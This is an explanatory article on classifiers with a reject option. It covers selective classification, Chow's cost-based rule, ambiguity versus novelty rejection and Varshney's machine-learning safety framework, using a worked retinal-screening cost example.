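# Reject options in classifiers: abstaining under data and model uncertainty in safety-critical decisions

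## What a reject option is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, or classes. For example, a classifier for retinal photographs takes a picture of the back of the eye and returns either "disease" or "no disease". Engineers train it by collecting many photographs labeled with the right answer and running a learning algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels.

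An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, even a photograph so blurred that no doctor would read it. A classifier with a reject option has one more output, "no prediction". When it returns that output, it abstains, or rejects the input, and the case goes elsewhere, usually to a human operator. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) surveyed the field in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. They found that medicine was the most common application, because a wrong diagnosis can do serious harm, but that there were still few papers on practical uses of any kind.

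Most classifiers compute class probabilities before they return a class. These are numbers between 0 and 1, one for each class, that add up to 1. A photograph might get 0.93 for "no disease" and 0.07 for "disease", and the classifier returns the class with the larger number. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 93% of the photographs that get 0.93 for "no disease" come from patients without the disease. The probabilities are often poorly calibrated in practice, but much of what follows requires only that higher probabilities go with more trustworthy answers.

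### The running example

The calculations from here on use one invented example. A screening service receives retinal photographs of 1,000 patients a day. For each patient, its software can clear the patient, flag disease, or pass the photograph to a trained human grader. A missed disease carries a penalty of 100 units, a false alarm 10, a human review 1, and a correct automatic answer 0. The ratios are meant to be roughly sensible, because a missed disease may lead to loss of sight, a false alarm causes a needless appointment and some worry, and a review takes a few minutes of the grader's time.

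Sending every photograph to the grader costs 1,000 units a day, the same as ten missed cases. Software that never abstains is therefore cheaper than the grader only if its misses and false alarms together come to less than 1,000 units. The reject option opens up the ground in between. Suppose the software decided 800 cases by itself, with 2 misses and 15 false alarms, and the grader read the other 200. The day would cost 200 + 150 + 200 = 550 units. (The review price covers the grader's time only. A grader who misreads a photograph adds the 100 or the 10 on top.)

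### Predictor, rejector and threshold

Hendrickx and colleagues describe a model with a reject option as a pair of functions. The predictor $h$ takes an input $x$ and returns a class $h(x)$. The rejector $r$ returns a number, and the sign of that number settles whether the prediction goes out:

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } r(x) > 0 \\ \emptyset & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\emptyset$ stands for "no prediction". The rejector is meant to identify the inputs on which the predictor is wrong. Doing this perfectly would require the right answer for every input, which would make the predictor unnecessary. Real rejectors instead use a confidence score, which ranks inputs by how much their predictions can be trusted. The threshold is the value of the score at which the system switches between predicting and abstaining.

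The simplest confidence score is the largest class probability, which Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) use as their basic illustration in *Classification with Reject Option*. A photograph with class probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07 scores 0.93, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.55. With a threshold of 0.80, the software classifies the first photograph and passes the second to the grader.

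Two quantities describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it predicts, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write $g(x) = 1$ for an accepted input and $g(x) = 0$ for a rejected one. With $\ell$ for the loss, $y$ for the true class and $E$ for the average over all the inputs the system will meet, the definitions are:

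$$\text{coverage } \phi = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk } R = \frac{E[\ell(h(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Dividing by $\phi$ makes $R$ an average over only the accepted cases. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, selective risk is the error rate on those cases.

A toy example shows how the two quantities change. The classifier gives ten photographs scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.83, 0.76, 0.69, 0.61 and 0.54, and it misclassifies the ones that score 0.88, 0.69 and 0.54.

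| Threshold | Cases accepted | Coverage | Errors among accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 0.60 | 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |

As the threshold rises, coverage and the number of errors can only fall or stay the same. Selective risk usually falls too, but it can rise. When the threshold goes from 0.70 to 0.80, the system rejects a correct answer but keeps the error it made with 0.88 confidence, so the error rate on the remaining cases goes up slightly. To remove that error, the system has to reject six of the ten cases, including three it had right. A better confidence score would have ranked all three errors lowest, and the system could then have kept 70% of the cases with no errors.

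Real classifiers show a milder form of the same trade-off between error and coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 93.54% of the validation images correctly when it could not reject any. They then set thresholds for several target error rates and checked the results on images they had held back. For a target of 5%, the network classified 96.0% of the images, with an error rate of 4.86%. For a target of 1%, it classified 78.6%, with an error rate of 0.92%. Cutting the error rate from about 6.5% to under 1% therefore meant rejecting a little over a fifth of the images. The network is old and the images were easy, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but don't indicate how well a medical system would perform. In *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture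 slides, Dietterich reports a greater loss of coverage in an unpublished experiment on handwritten digits. With a threshold of 0.87, 99.87% of the classifier's answers were correct, but it rejected 33.4% of the digits.

Coverage and selective risk trade off, so a designer has to define the best balance between them. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes two definitions. The designer can set a maximum selective risk and maximise coverage within it, or can assign penalties to errors and rejections and minimise the total, as in the screening example.

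Both formulations come from work on machines that read print. At the Burroughs Corporation, Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied how to recognise characters degraded by worn printing and noisy equipment. Chow treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory, assigning a weight to each consequence of the system's decisions and minimising the expected risk. As an alternative, Chow minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate. VisionBib's *General Character Recognition Issues*, an annotated bibliography, lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate, along with the optimum rejection rule now named after Chow, which derives the threshold from the costs of error and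 of review.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the newer name "selective classification" for the reject option and called its trade-off "risk-coverage". Papers now use both names, as well as "abstention".

### Two reasons to reject

Chow's rule applies when the designer knows the true class probabilities. A learned classifier has only estimates of them, so it can go wrong in more ways. Hendrickx and colleagues group these into two grounds for rejection.

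Ambiguity rejection means abstaining where the model cannot distinguish between the classes. For example, a sharp, well-lit photograph might show a single faint red dot near its edge. In some patients such a dot is a first small bleed and in others a harmless fleck, but the two look identical at the camera's resolution. More photographs would not help, because the information needed to distinguish them is missing from the picture itself. Ambiguity can also come from the model. If the learning algorithm can only draw a straight boundary between the classes and the true boundary is curved, the model makes errors where the two boundaries differ, and more data will not fix this. A more flexible model might, but it tends to need more training data and computing, and it can fit chance patterns in the training set. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues add wrong labels in the training data as another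 cause.

Bad fit is harder to detect than class overlap because a badly fitted model's own class probabilities can be high where its decision boundary is wrong.

Novelty rejection means abstaining because the input is unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the service trained its software on images of adult retinas, all taken with one type of camera, and a clinic sends in an image of a premature baby's retina taken with another. A specialist in infant eyes may find the image easy to read, but the patterns the classifier learned from adults may not apply to it. Hendrickx and colleagues list other causes of novelty: a broken sensor, an image altered to mislead the classifier, or a gradual drift in the data after the system goes into use.

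Class probabilities are a poor guard against novelty. They have to add up to 1 however strange the input is, so the baby's retina may well come out as "no disease, 0.97". A similar problem arises with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes and measures how far each input lies from it. An input very close to the boundary is ambiguous, and one at a moderate distance is usually safe. A simple threshold would treat an input at an extreme distance as the safest of all, but it may be that far away because it resembles nothing in the training set. Some of the methods in the survey therefore reject inputs that are extremely far from the boundary as well as those very close to it.

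Research on uncertainty uses a related pair of terms. Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, remains however much training data is added, because the same input can have different labels. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the model has not learned, and more knowledge or data would in principle remove it. The two pairs of terms nearly match. The red dot is an example of data uncertainty, and the baby's retina is an example of model uncertainty. The straight line through a curved boundary causes confusion because it is also model uncertainty, but Hendrickx and colleagues classify it as ambiguity. Measuring model uncertainty is harder than reading off the largest class probability.

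### Where the rejector sits

The reasons for rejection limit how an engineer can build the rejector. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish three architectures by what passes between the predictor and the rejector during prediction.

A *separated* rejector filters inputs before they reach the predictor. In the screening service, it would compare each photograph with the training set and send unusual ones to the grader without running the classifier. Because it doesn't use the classifier's output, it works with any classifier, including one that the service bought and cannot alter. It also saves computing, and the reason for a rejection is clear. However, it cannot detect the classifier's mistakes. The photograph with the red dot resembles the training set, so the filter lets it through. Engineers therefore typically use this design only to detect novel inputs. Some outlier detectors are poorly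 suited even to that task because they cannot score a new input higher than the most unusual training example. A threshold on such a score either rejects nothing or starts rejecting data like the training set.

A *dependent* rejector uses the predictor's output to decide when to abstain. Examples include a threshold on the largest class probability and a panel of separately trained classifiers that abstains when its members disagree. A dependent rejector is the natural design for handling ambiguity, and an engineer can add it to a finished classifier without retraining. However, it can only be as good as its confidence score. Most of the classifiers in this literature learn what separates the classes and nothing about what a normal input looks like, so a rejector that depends on them can't recognize novel inputs either. The design also wastes some training, because the classifier is trained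 before the threshold is set, and part of that training goes into separating cases that the system will later reject.

An *integrated* rejector avoids that waste by making rejection one of the model's outputs. Training then penalizes errors and rejections together. One version draws two boundaries instead of the usual one and abstains on inputs that fall between them, so it handles only ambiguity. Neural-network versions add a rejection output to a shared network and can catch either ambiguity or novelty, depending on the design. Dietterich, reviewing one such network, concluded that joint training beat a threshold on class probabilities because the network focused on separating the images it would keep. He also noted that its developers had not compared it with calibrated probabilities, so the size of the advantage remains somewhat uncertain.

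The integrated design takes more work to build, because it needs a purpose-built learning algorithm, and usually more work to change. If the price of a human review in the screening service rose from 1 unit to 2, a dependent rejector would need a new threshold, while an integrated one would generally need retraining.

In principle, a single model could detect both novelty and ambiguity by learning the full joint distribution of inputs and labels. A low probability for the input would signal novelty, and evenly split class probabilities would signal ambiguity. But the model would have to learn how all the features of an input vary together, which is very hard for something with as many pixels as a retinal photograph. It is more practical for the screening service to combine two rejectors, a separated filter for unfamiliar photographs and a dependent threshold for ambiguous ones, and to abstain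 if either rejects the photograph. Hendrickx and colleagues note that an unfamiliar photograph that also falls near the class boundary can trigger both rejectors, and this simple "or" rule does not record which reason was the real one. That information would be useful to the service because a faint red dot may require a second photograph or a different test, while a run of unfamiliar images may mean that somebody should check the camera.

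## Deciding whether abstention makes the system safer: Varshney's framework

A reject option costs money because people have to review the cases the software passes on, so a designer needs some reason to think it will prevent harm. Kush Varshney, a machine-learning researcher at IBM, developed a general account of when a reject option should do so. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) noted that most fields define safety through their own rules, such as those for toys or chemical plants, and looked for a definition that would also cover software that learns. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) extended the account to surgical robots and self-driving cars, and revised it in 2017.

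### Harm, risk and epistemic uncertainty

In Varshney's framework, an unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost to people exceeds some threshold. A missed disease is a harm, for example, while a badly compressed video is only a nuisance. If the designer knows how probable a harm is, they can calculate its expected cost, which is the risk. If they don't fully know the probability but could in principle learn it, the uncertainty is epistemic. Safety means reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty, or in Varshney's words "both the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected harms". For outcomes below the harm threshold, the designer only needs to reduce risk.

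Both parts of the definition apply to the retinal service. Suppose the software misses a disease in 2 of every 800 ordinary photographs that it decides. The risk from these misses is their expected cost, 200 / 800 = 0.25 units per photograph. Nobody has counted how often the software is wrong on premature babies, so we can't calculate the same figure for the premature baby's retina.

The definition comes from N. Möller's work on the concepts of risk and safety and from a 2008 article by Möller and S. O. Hansson on the principles of engineering safety. Varshney applied it to machine learning, where "risk" already had a technical meaning and the standard objective did not account for epistemic uncertainty.

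Varshney also used the definition to sort applications into two types. Type A applications support decisions that can change a person's life, such as medical diagnosis, lending and prison sentencing. Type B applications have low stakes and operate at a very large scale, such as picking the top story on a news site. Engineers working on Type B systems can train on billions of examples and test changes on live users, so they face less epistemic uncertainty. Varshney concedes that there was no reason in advance to expect low stakes and low uncertainty to go together. He thinks minimising average error is sufficient for Type B but not for Type A, which includes the retinal service.

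The boundary between the two categories isn't always clear. Varshney and Alemzadeh exclude harms that are both delayed and only hypothetical, such as the income somebody might eventually lose because of a biased job advertisement. Delay alone can't be the reason for excluding them, though. Untreated eye disease may take years to destroy a patient's sight, but a safety analysis would still include a missed diagnosis.

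### Why a low average error is not enough

Most learning algorithms follow a principle called empirical risk minimisation. Ideally the algorithm would find the predictor $h$ with the lowest risk $R(h) = E[\ell(h(x), y)]$, the average loss over all the cases that the system could meet. It can't calculate that average without knowing the distribution of the cases, so it minimises the average loss on $m$ training examples instead:

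$$R_{\text{emp}}(h) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

With enough training examples, the average loss on those examples comes close to the expected loss on later cases, provided that both come from the same distribution. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe several ways a predictor with a low average training loss can still cause harm.

One problem is that the training examples can come from a different distribution than the cases the classifier is used on. For example, a classifier trained in a city hospital may be used in a rural clinic with a different mix of patients. Statisticians can correct for some mismatches, but they need information about the new distribution, which is sometimes unavailable.

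Training examples can also come from the right distribution but leave large regions of the input space empty, because some combinations of features are rare. The predictor still returns an answer in those regions, but it depends entirely on inductive bias, the assumptions built into the type of model, for instance that a straight line separates the classes.

The theory behind empirical risk minimisation also concerns long-run averages, but a system may handle only a few cases in use, and a patient is one case. Suppose a small clinic sends the service 40 of the 800 photographs that the software decides each day. At 2 misses per 800, the clinic expects 0.1 misses a day. On about nine days in ten it sees none. On the other days it sees at least one, which is a miss rate of at least 2.5%, or ten times the average. Varshney and Alemzadeh count this as uncertainty. By their own definition it looks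 more like risk, since the designer in this example knows the miss rate and the bad days are ordinary chance. This variation is a good reason to look beyond the average, but a filter for unfamiliar inputs would not help with it.

Finally, the loss function may not measure what people care about. A standard loss counts how often the predicted class differs from the true one. Software that makes 12 misses and 3 false alarms (15 errors) therefore scores better than software that makes 2 misses and 15 false alarms (17 errors). With the penalties in the running example, however, the first has a total penalty of 1,230 units and the second 350. Even those penalties are crude, because the harm from an error can depend on the input as well as on the two classes. For example, missing a disease in one eye is worse for a patient who has already lost the sight of the other.

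People can also disagree about which outcomes are bad. Varshney and Alemzadeh worked on approving solar panel loans for poor households in rural India. An applicant wants the loan whatever the data indicate, while the lender wants to approve only applicants likely to repay. Using applicants' surnames raised the classifier's accuracy by a couple of percentage points, but surnames in that region indicate religion and caste, so using them made the system less fair. A reject option based on the lender's loss function would have treated those predictions as improvements.

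Abstention can help with the first two problems if the system can recognise the cases they affect. It can't correct a loss function that measures the wrong thing, because the same function usually determines which predictions count as good enough to keep.

### Four ways to make a system safer

Möller and Hansson grouped the safety measures used across engineering into four strategies, and Varshney found counterparts for each in machine learning.

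*Inherently safe design* removes the hazard altogether, as when a builder fills an airship with something other than hydrogen. In machine learning it can mean requiring a model that people can read. Varshney and colleagues at IBM built a classifier to predict which employees would resign within six months, using a method that produces explicit rules. They found that some rules depended on contracts that had tied staff to IBM for a fixed period after it bought their company. The pattern held in the old data but would not hold in future, so they could remove it. According to Varshney and Alemzadeh, explaining an opaque model afterwards doesn't qualify as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions.

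*Safety reserves* make a system stronger than its expected load requires. The counterpart is to train for the worst plausible conditions. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the designer does not know, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the lowest risk that any model could reach if they did know it. The designer then picks the model that minimises

$$\max_{\theta}\, \big( R(h, \theta) - R^*(\theta) \big)$$

Suppose either 2% or 10% of the patients at a new clinic have the disease, and nobody knows which. Model A would have an average loss of 0.30 units per patient at 2% and 1.50 at 10%. Model B would have losses of 0.40 and 1.00, and the best possible model for each case would have losses of 0.25 and 0.80. Model A could therefore do 0.70 worse than the best possible model, while model B could do at most 0.20 worse. The designer picks B, even though A has the lower loss if the share is 2%.

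Under *safe fail*, a system may fail at its task but remains safe when it does. Examples are an electrical fuse, the safety valve on a boiler and the dead man's switch that stops a train when the driver lets go. Varshney puts the reject option in this category.

*Procedural safeguards* are measures outside the system's core function, such as audits, training and warning notices. Varshney's example for machine learning is publishing the training data along with the code so that outsiders can look for hazards in both.

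A designer can combine these, and sometimes should choose one of the others over abstention. If the software has learned a misleading pattern and the engineers can find it, removing the pattern protects every later patient, while a reject option protects only those whose cases trigger it.

### How a classifier fails safely, and when it does not

In Varshney's account, a classifier fails safely when it abstains and a human operator decides instead. Abstaining keeps an uncertain prediction from determining what happens to the patient, but it does not reduce the classifier's uncertainty.

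Classifiers with a reject option usually abstain when an input is close to the decision boundary. Varshney's main argument is that distance from the boundary is a fair guide to confidence where training examples are dense, because the algorithm places the boundary where the two classes overlap. Where examples are sparse or absent, distance means very little, because the boundary only extends the shape the model assumes. Two models that fit the training data equally well can put the boundary in quite different places, with no examples there to determine which is right.

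A simplified classifier with a single feature shows how this goes wrong. Say the feature is the darkness of the darkest spot in a photograph, and it runs from 0 to 10 in the training set. The algorithm has fitted a standard formula,

$$P(\text{disease}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u - 5)}}$$

where $u$ is the darkness. A spot of 5.2 gets a probability of 0.55, and with a threshold of 0.80 the software passes it to the grader. A spot of 9 gets 0.98, which the training examples support. Now a speck of dirt on the lens produces a spot of 20, twice as dark as anything in the training set. The formula gives 0.9999997. The software flags disease with more confidence than it has ever had in a real bleed, and raising the threshold to 0.99 or 0.999 would not stop it.

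Varshney concludes that the usual trigger is the wrong one in sparse regions, and that an input with a rare combination of features should always go to manual examination. In practice that means combining a novelty filter with a confidence threshold, as already proposed for the screening service. If $p(x)$ is the density of training examples around the input and $s(x)$ is the confidence score, the system predicts only when

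$$p(x) \ge \delta \quad \text{and} \quad s(x) \ge t$$

for some minimum density $\delta$ and threshold $t$. A high confidence score can't compensate for a low density.

The data in the IBM resignation project included one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody else in the data was similar. Any prediction would have rested on inductive bias alone, so such cases went to people for inspection. This rule is sensible for someone that unusual, but it needs a threshold for how rare a case must be. Without one, it would send nearly everyone to manual inspection, because twenty yes-or-no facts about each employee allow about a million combinations, more than the number of people at most companies.

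Varshney and Alemzadeh add that manual examination also takes time, which Varshney's first paper did not mention. When decisions must be made in milliseconds, they write, the only options are those like the dead man's switch, which stop operations in a reasonable manner. Their two physical examples show that stopping can itself be a problem.

In robotic surgery, the fallbacks are to restart the system, reschedule the operation or continue by hand. Varshney and Alemzadeh drew on 14 years of reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device incidents. Incidents occurred despite the robots' existing safe-fail mechanisms, often through a combination of instrument faults, surgeons' actions and patients' medical histories. The harms included interrupted procedures and minor injuries. Because a safe fail may itself interrupt an operation, a designer has to count interruptions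 among the harms of abstaining. Unfamiliar situations are also likely in surgery, because surgical robots often learn from skilled surgeons performing elementary stitching movements, and real operations include much else.

For self-driving cars, Varshney and Alemzadeh describe mechanisms that detect a failure or an unconfident prediction and then switch to a backup system or return control to the driver. They discuss a 2016 crash in which a car did not brake for a truck, and attribute it to rare circumstances, including the truck's height and its white colour against a bright sky. They misidentify who died. The NTSB found in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the car's driver was killed and the truck driver was unhurt. The car, a Tesla Model S, was using cruise control and a lane-keeping system that left the driver responsible, so it was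 not self-driving.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It added that the system's design had allowed him to disengage from driving for long periods. The car's collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate. The system therefore never signalled uncertainty or raised an alarm, even a late one, and the driver, who was supposed to be the safeguard, was not watching. A handover might have been difficult even with an alarm, since the car was recorded at 74 mph, or about 108 feet per second.

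### Questions for the retinal service

Varshney's argument suggests what a designer should ask before adding a reject option:

- Is the outcome bad enough to count as harm?
- Can abstention catch the kind of uncertainty that leads to it?
- Is the person safe once the system has abstained?
- Is there enough time for somebody to step in?
- Who receives the case, and do they know something that the software doesn't?

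For the service, a missed disease is clearly a harm, but a false alarm probably isn't, since the patient has a worrying week and then an appointment at which a doctor examines the eye anyway. So epistemic uncertainty matters most when the software is about to clear a patient. The service may still want to review doubtful alarms, because a review costs 1 unit and a false alarm 10, but this would reduce ordinary costs rather than harm.

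The second question has a mixed answer. A threshold on class probabilities can reject the photograph with the faint red dot, and a filter for unusual photographs may reject the one of the premature baby's retina. Neither will catch an error when the photograph resembles the training data and the predicted class has a high probability. Suppose one clinic treats mainly sick patients and its camera prints a small mark in the corner of each picture. The software may learn to treat the mark as a sign of disease and its absence as a sign of health. Photographs with and without the mark are both common in the training set, and the class probabilities are high, so both rejectors let the errors through. To prevent these errors, the service needs inherently safe design, starting with cropping out the mark.

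Abstaining leaves the patient undiagnosed, which is safe only as long as the delay does no harm. Most patients in a screening programme can probably wait a few days. But if the photograph sits unread in a queue and the clinic assumes that no report means no disease, the result is the same as if the software had cleared the patient. The service has to show the clinic a separate "not yet read" status that can't be mistaken for a clear result.

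Decisions here don't have to be made in milliseconds, so the time constraint is staffing. If a review takes three minutes, the 200 photographs rejected each day in the running example need ten hours of reading, which is too much for one grader. If a faulty camera made another 400 photographs look unfamiliar, the total would rise to thirty hours. The service needs a plan for such days before it sets any threshold. That plan can't be to accept more of the software's answers, because they are least trustworthy on those days.

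Who should receive a case depends on why the software rejected it. The red dot needs a second photograph or another test, no matter who reviews it. The baby's retina needs a specialist in infant eyes, because a grader trained on adults may not be able to read it. If the service sends both to the same grader without further instructions, it will pay for two reviews and may gain little from either.

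### What the framework leaves open

These answers required much judgement, because Varshney provides no way to measure epistemic uncertainty. He also sets no threshold for how severe an outcome must be to count as harm, or for how rare an input must be before the software should abstain. He describes the strategies as "far from fully developed", and the two papers contain no experiment comparing a system with and without abstention.

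This matters when the two halves of the definition conflict. Suppose a stricter filter would reject another 50 unusual photographs a day that the software now classifies. The extra reviews cost 50 units a day. If the filter prevents one missed disease every two days, it breaks even, but if it prevents one a month, it costs about fifteen times what it saves. Under Varshney's definition, reducing epistemic uncertainty counts in the filter's favour, but the definition provides no way to weigh that benefit against the 50 units.

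The framework also assumes a competent reviewer. Varshney describes a human operator who examines the case and provides the answer, but doesn't discuss what happens if that answer is wrong. Reviewers make mistakes, and rejected cases are likely to include the hardest ones. Abstention reduces harm only where the reviewer outperforms the software on those cases by enough to outweigh the cost of the review.

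A deeper objection comes from Bayesian decision theory, in which a person can express any uncertainty as a probability. On this view there is no separate category of epistemic uncertainty for safety to reduce. Suppose the software gives an unfamiliar photograph a 0.5% chance of disease. Clearing the patient has an expected cost of 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 units, less than the 1 unit for a review. A Bayesian would say that this calculation is incomplete. Perhaps there is a 10% chance that the software's answer is worthless for this kind of photograph, in which case the chance of disease is 10%. The overall chance is then

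$$0.9 \times 0.005 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.0145$$

and the expected cost is 1.45 units, so the photograph should go to the grader. Minimising risk alone has led to the decision that Varshney wanted.

Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that some decision theorists hold this view, but reply only that they maintain the distinction, following Möller, which states a position more than it argues for one. A better defence is that nobody has measured the 10% chance that the software's answer is worthless. If that chance were 2%, the expected cost would be 0.69 units and the service should clear the patient. The decision depends on this number, and writing it as a probability can make it look better founded than it is.

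A designer who refuses to use such a number and plans for the worst case instead still has to say which cases are possible. If the chance of disease in an unfamiliar photograph could be anything up to 50%, the worst expected cost is 50 units and the grader should read all such photographs. If it could be anything up to 0.9%, the grader should read none. Both approaches need a judgement about unfamiliar inputs that the training data can't supply and the software's 0.5% doesn't include. Keeping epistemic uncertainty separate is useful in practice because it forces the designer to make this judgement openly.

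### Later versions and current engineering guidance

Varshney kept the distinction in his 2022 book *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. An early version of its chapter on the subject, Manning's *Safety*, pairs data uncertainty with probability and epistemic uncertainty with "possibility", and describes safety as minimising both. The chapter also places the question at the start of a project. Readers imagine working at a fictional lender and specifying what the system must do before training anything. That is the right moment to ask the questions above, since a service with no specialist in infant eyes may decide not to accept infants at all.

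Varshney (2022) gave safe fail a more specific form in a talk, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming*. He paired it with safety margins and linked the two to uncertainty quantification and selective classification. His example was a skin classifier that defers to a dermatologist when its confidence is low. This trigger is narrower than his 2016 rule because low confidence and rarity differ, and the confidence score would have to cover both.

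The talk also partly addressed the missing reviewer. Varshney modelled a person who combines a machine's output with their own observations, and presented a proof that the pair makes fewer errors when the machine provides a graded output rather than a yes or no. The proof assumes that, within each class, the person's observations are independent of the machine's. A grader who looks at the same photograph as the software violates this assumption, though also having the patient's history brings the grader closer to meeting it.

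Safety engineers have reached similar advice from a different definition of safety. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, covers learned components in vehicles, medical robots and other physical systems. It adapts its definition from an international standard. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. The definition has no separate term for uncertainty. Unlike Varshney's, it includes a point at which engineers may stop reducing risk, although the committee admits that agreeing on a tolerable level is difficult.

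In discussing design, the National Academies committee contrasts the best image classifier it cites, which was right 97.0% of the time on a standard test, with a common requirement that a safety-critical system fail no more than once in a billion. The gap is a factor of about 30 million. As one remedy, the committee proposes that the component estimate its uncertainty on each input, so that it is very accurate when the estimated uncertainty is low and another safeguard takes over when it is high. This works like a reject option, though the committee doesn't call it one. It can close part of the gap, but nothing suggests that abstention alone could close all of it. When Geifman and El-Yaniv's network rejected a fifth of its images, its error rate fell by a factor of seven.

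The committee also considers responses that fall between predicting and abstaining. If a car's vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies recommend that the car slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night. Gathering more information while acting cautiously is often better than either guessing or stopping. The retinal service could likewise check each photograph while the patient is still in the chair and ask for a second one if the first is doubtful. A second photograph would cost less than a later appointment and might settle some cases without a grader.

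The committee is more cautious than Varshney about unfamiliar inputs. His rule sends every rare case to a person, which assumes that the system can identify rare cases. The committee points out that novelty detectors make errors too, because a neural network learns to represent only the features that its training task required. If a new disease changes the retina in a way that never varied in the training photographs, the network may represent the diseased eye exactly as it represents a healthy one. Engineers can test a detector on held-back unusual inputs, but the result applies to future novelties only if they resemble the test inputs, and the committee concludes that nobody can check this before the system goes into use.

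It therefore calls for engineers to keep collecting the unfamiliar cases after launch, identifying them and retraining the system to handle them. For the retinal service, that means recording the final diagnosis for every photograph the filter rejects. The service should also send the grader a random sample of the photographs the filter accepts, because a new disease that the filter can't see will appear only among those.

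## Setting the rule from the costs of error and of review

The designer of a classifier that can abstain has to choose which cases it should refer for review. If errors and reviews have known costs, and the designer knows the probability of each class for every input, the best choice for each input is the option with the lowest expected cost. When all errors cost the same, this is Chow's rule.

### Chow's rule

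Suppose every error costs 1, every correct answer costs 0 and every rejection costs $d$. Let $P(k \mid x)$ be the probability that the true class of input $x$ is $k$. If the classifier returns class $k$, it is wrong with probability $1 - P(k \mid x)$, and since an error costs 1, this is also the expected cost. The cheapest class to return is therefore the most probable one. Abstaining costs $d$ whatever the true class turns out to be, so the classifier should abstain when

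$$1 - \max_k P(k \mid x) > d, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \max_k P(k \mid x) < 1 - d$$

If the two sides are equal, predicting and abstaining cost the same and the designer can choose either. Applying the rule to each input also minimises the total cost, because the total is a sum over inputs and the decision on one photograph doesn't change the cost of any other. (This stops being true if the grader can read only so many photographs a day.)

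Other prices reduce to the same form. If a correct answer costs $C_c$, a rejection $C_r$ and an error $C_e$, then

$$d = \frac{C_r - C_c}{C_e - C_c}$$

According to Hendrickx and colleagues, a rejection must cost more than a correct answer and less than an error ($C_c < C_r < C_e$). If it cost less than a correct answer, the system should reject everything, and if it cost more than an error, nothing. The threshold of 0.80 in the earlier illustrations corresponds to $d = 0.2$, so it suits a service for which one error is as bad as five reviews.

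With two classes, rejection is worthwhile only if its cost $d$ is less than half the cost of an error. The more probable class has a probability of at least one half, so if an error costs 1, guessing that class has an expected cost of at most one half. If $d$ is greater than that, guessing always has the lower expected cost, even on a photograph that is as likely to show disease as not. Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022) observed this limit in *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* when they tried a threshold of 0.5 on two-class data and the classifier rejected nothing. With $K$ classes the limit is $1 - 1/K$, so software that sorts eye disease into five stages could gain from rejection at any $d$ below 0.8.

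### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

In the screening service, a missed disease costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 10, and a review costs 1. For a patient whose probability of disease is $p$, the designer has to compare expected costs of $100p$ for clearing the patient, $10(1 - p)$ for flagging disease, and 1 for a review.

| Probability of disease | Clear | Flag | Review | Cheapest |
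|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 9.95 | 1 | Clear |
| 0.07 | 7 | 9.3 | 1 | Review |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 1 | Review |
| 0.95 | 95 | 0.5 | 1 | Flag |

Clearing has a lower expected cost than a review when $100p < 1$, so the service clears patients below $p = 0.01$. Flagging has a lower expected cost than a review when $10(1 - p) < 1$, so the service flags patients above $p = 0.90$. It sends everyone in between to the grader. *MOBA* (Guan, 2019) gives the general two-class rule in this form, with a lower and an upper threshold on the score for one class. If the two thresholds are equal, the rule is an ordinary classifier.

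The software needs a 99% probability of no disease to clear a patient but only a 90% probability of disease to flag one, so a single threshold on the largest class probability cannot serve both decisions. With a threshold of 0.90, the software would clear a patient with a 9% chance of disease, at an expected cost of 9 units, to avoid a review that costs 1 unit. With a threshold of 0.99, it would send the grader a patient with a 95% chance of disease, even though flagging that patient has an expected cost of only 0.5 units.

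If a review costs 3 units instead of 1, the same comparison gives thresholds of 0.03 and 0.70, so the band narrows from both sides. In general, with costs $c_m$ for a miss, $c_f$ for a false alarm and $c_r$ for a review, the service clears below $c_r / c_m$ and flags above $1 - c_r / c_f$. The band between them exists only if

$$\frac{c_r}{c_m} < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_f}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad c_r < \frac{c_m c_f}{c_m + c_f}$$

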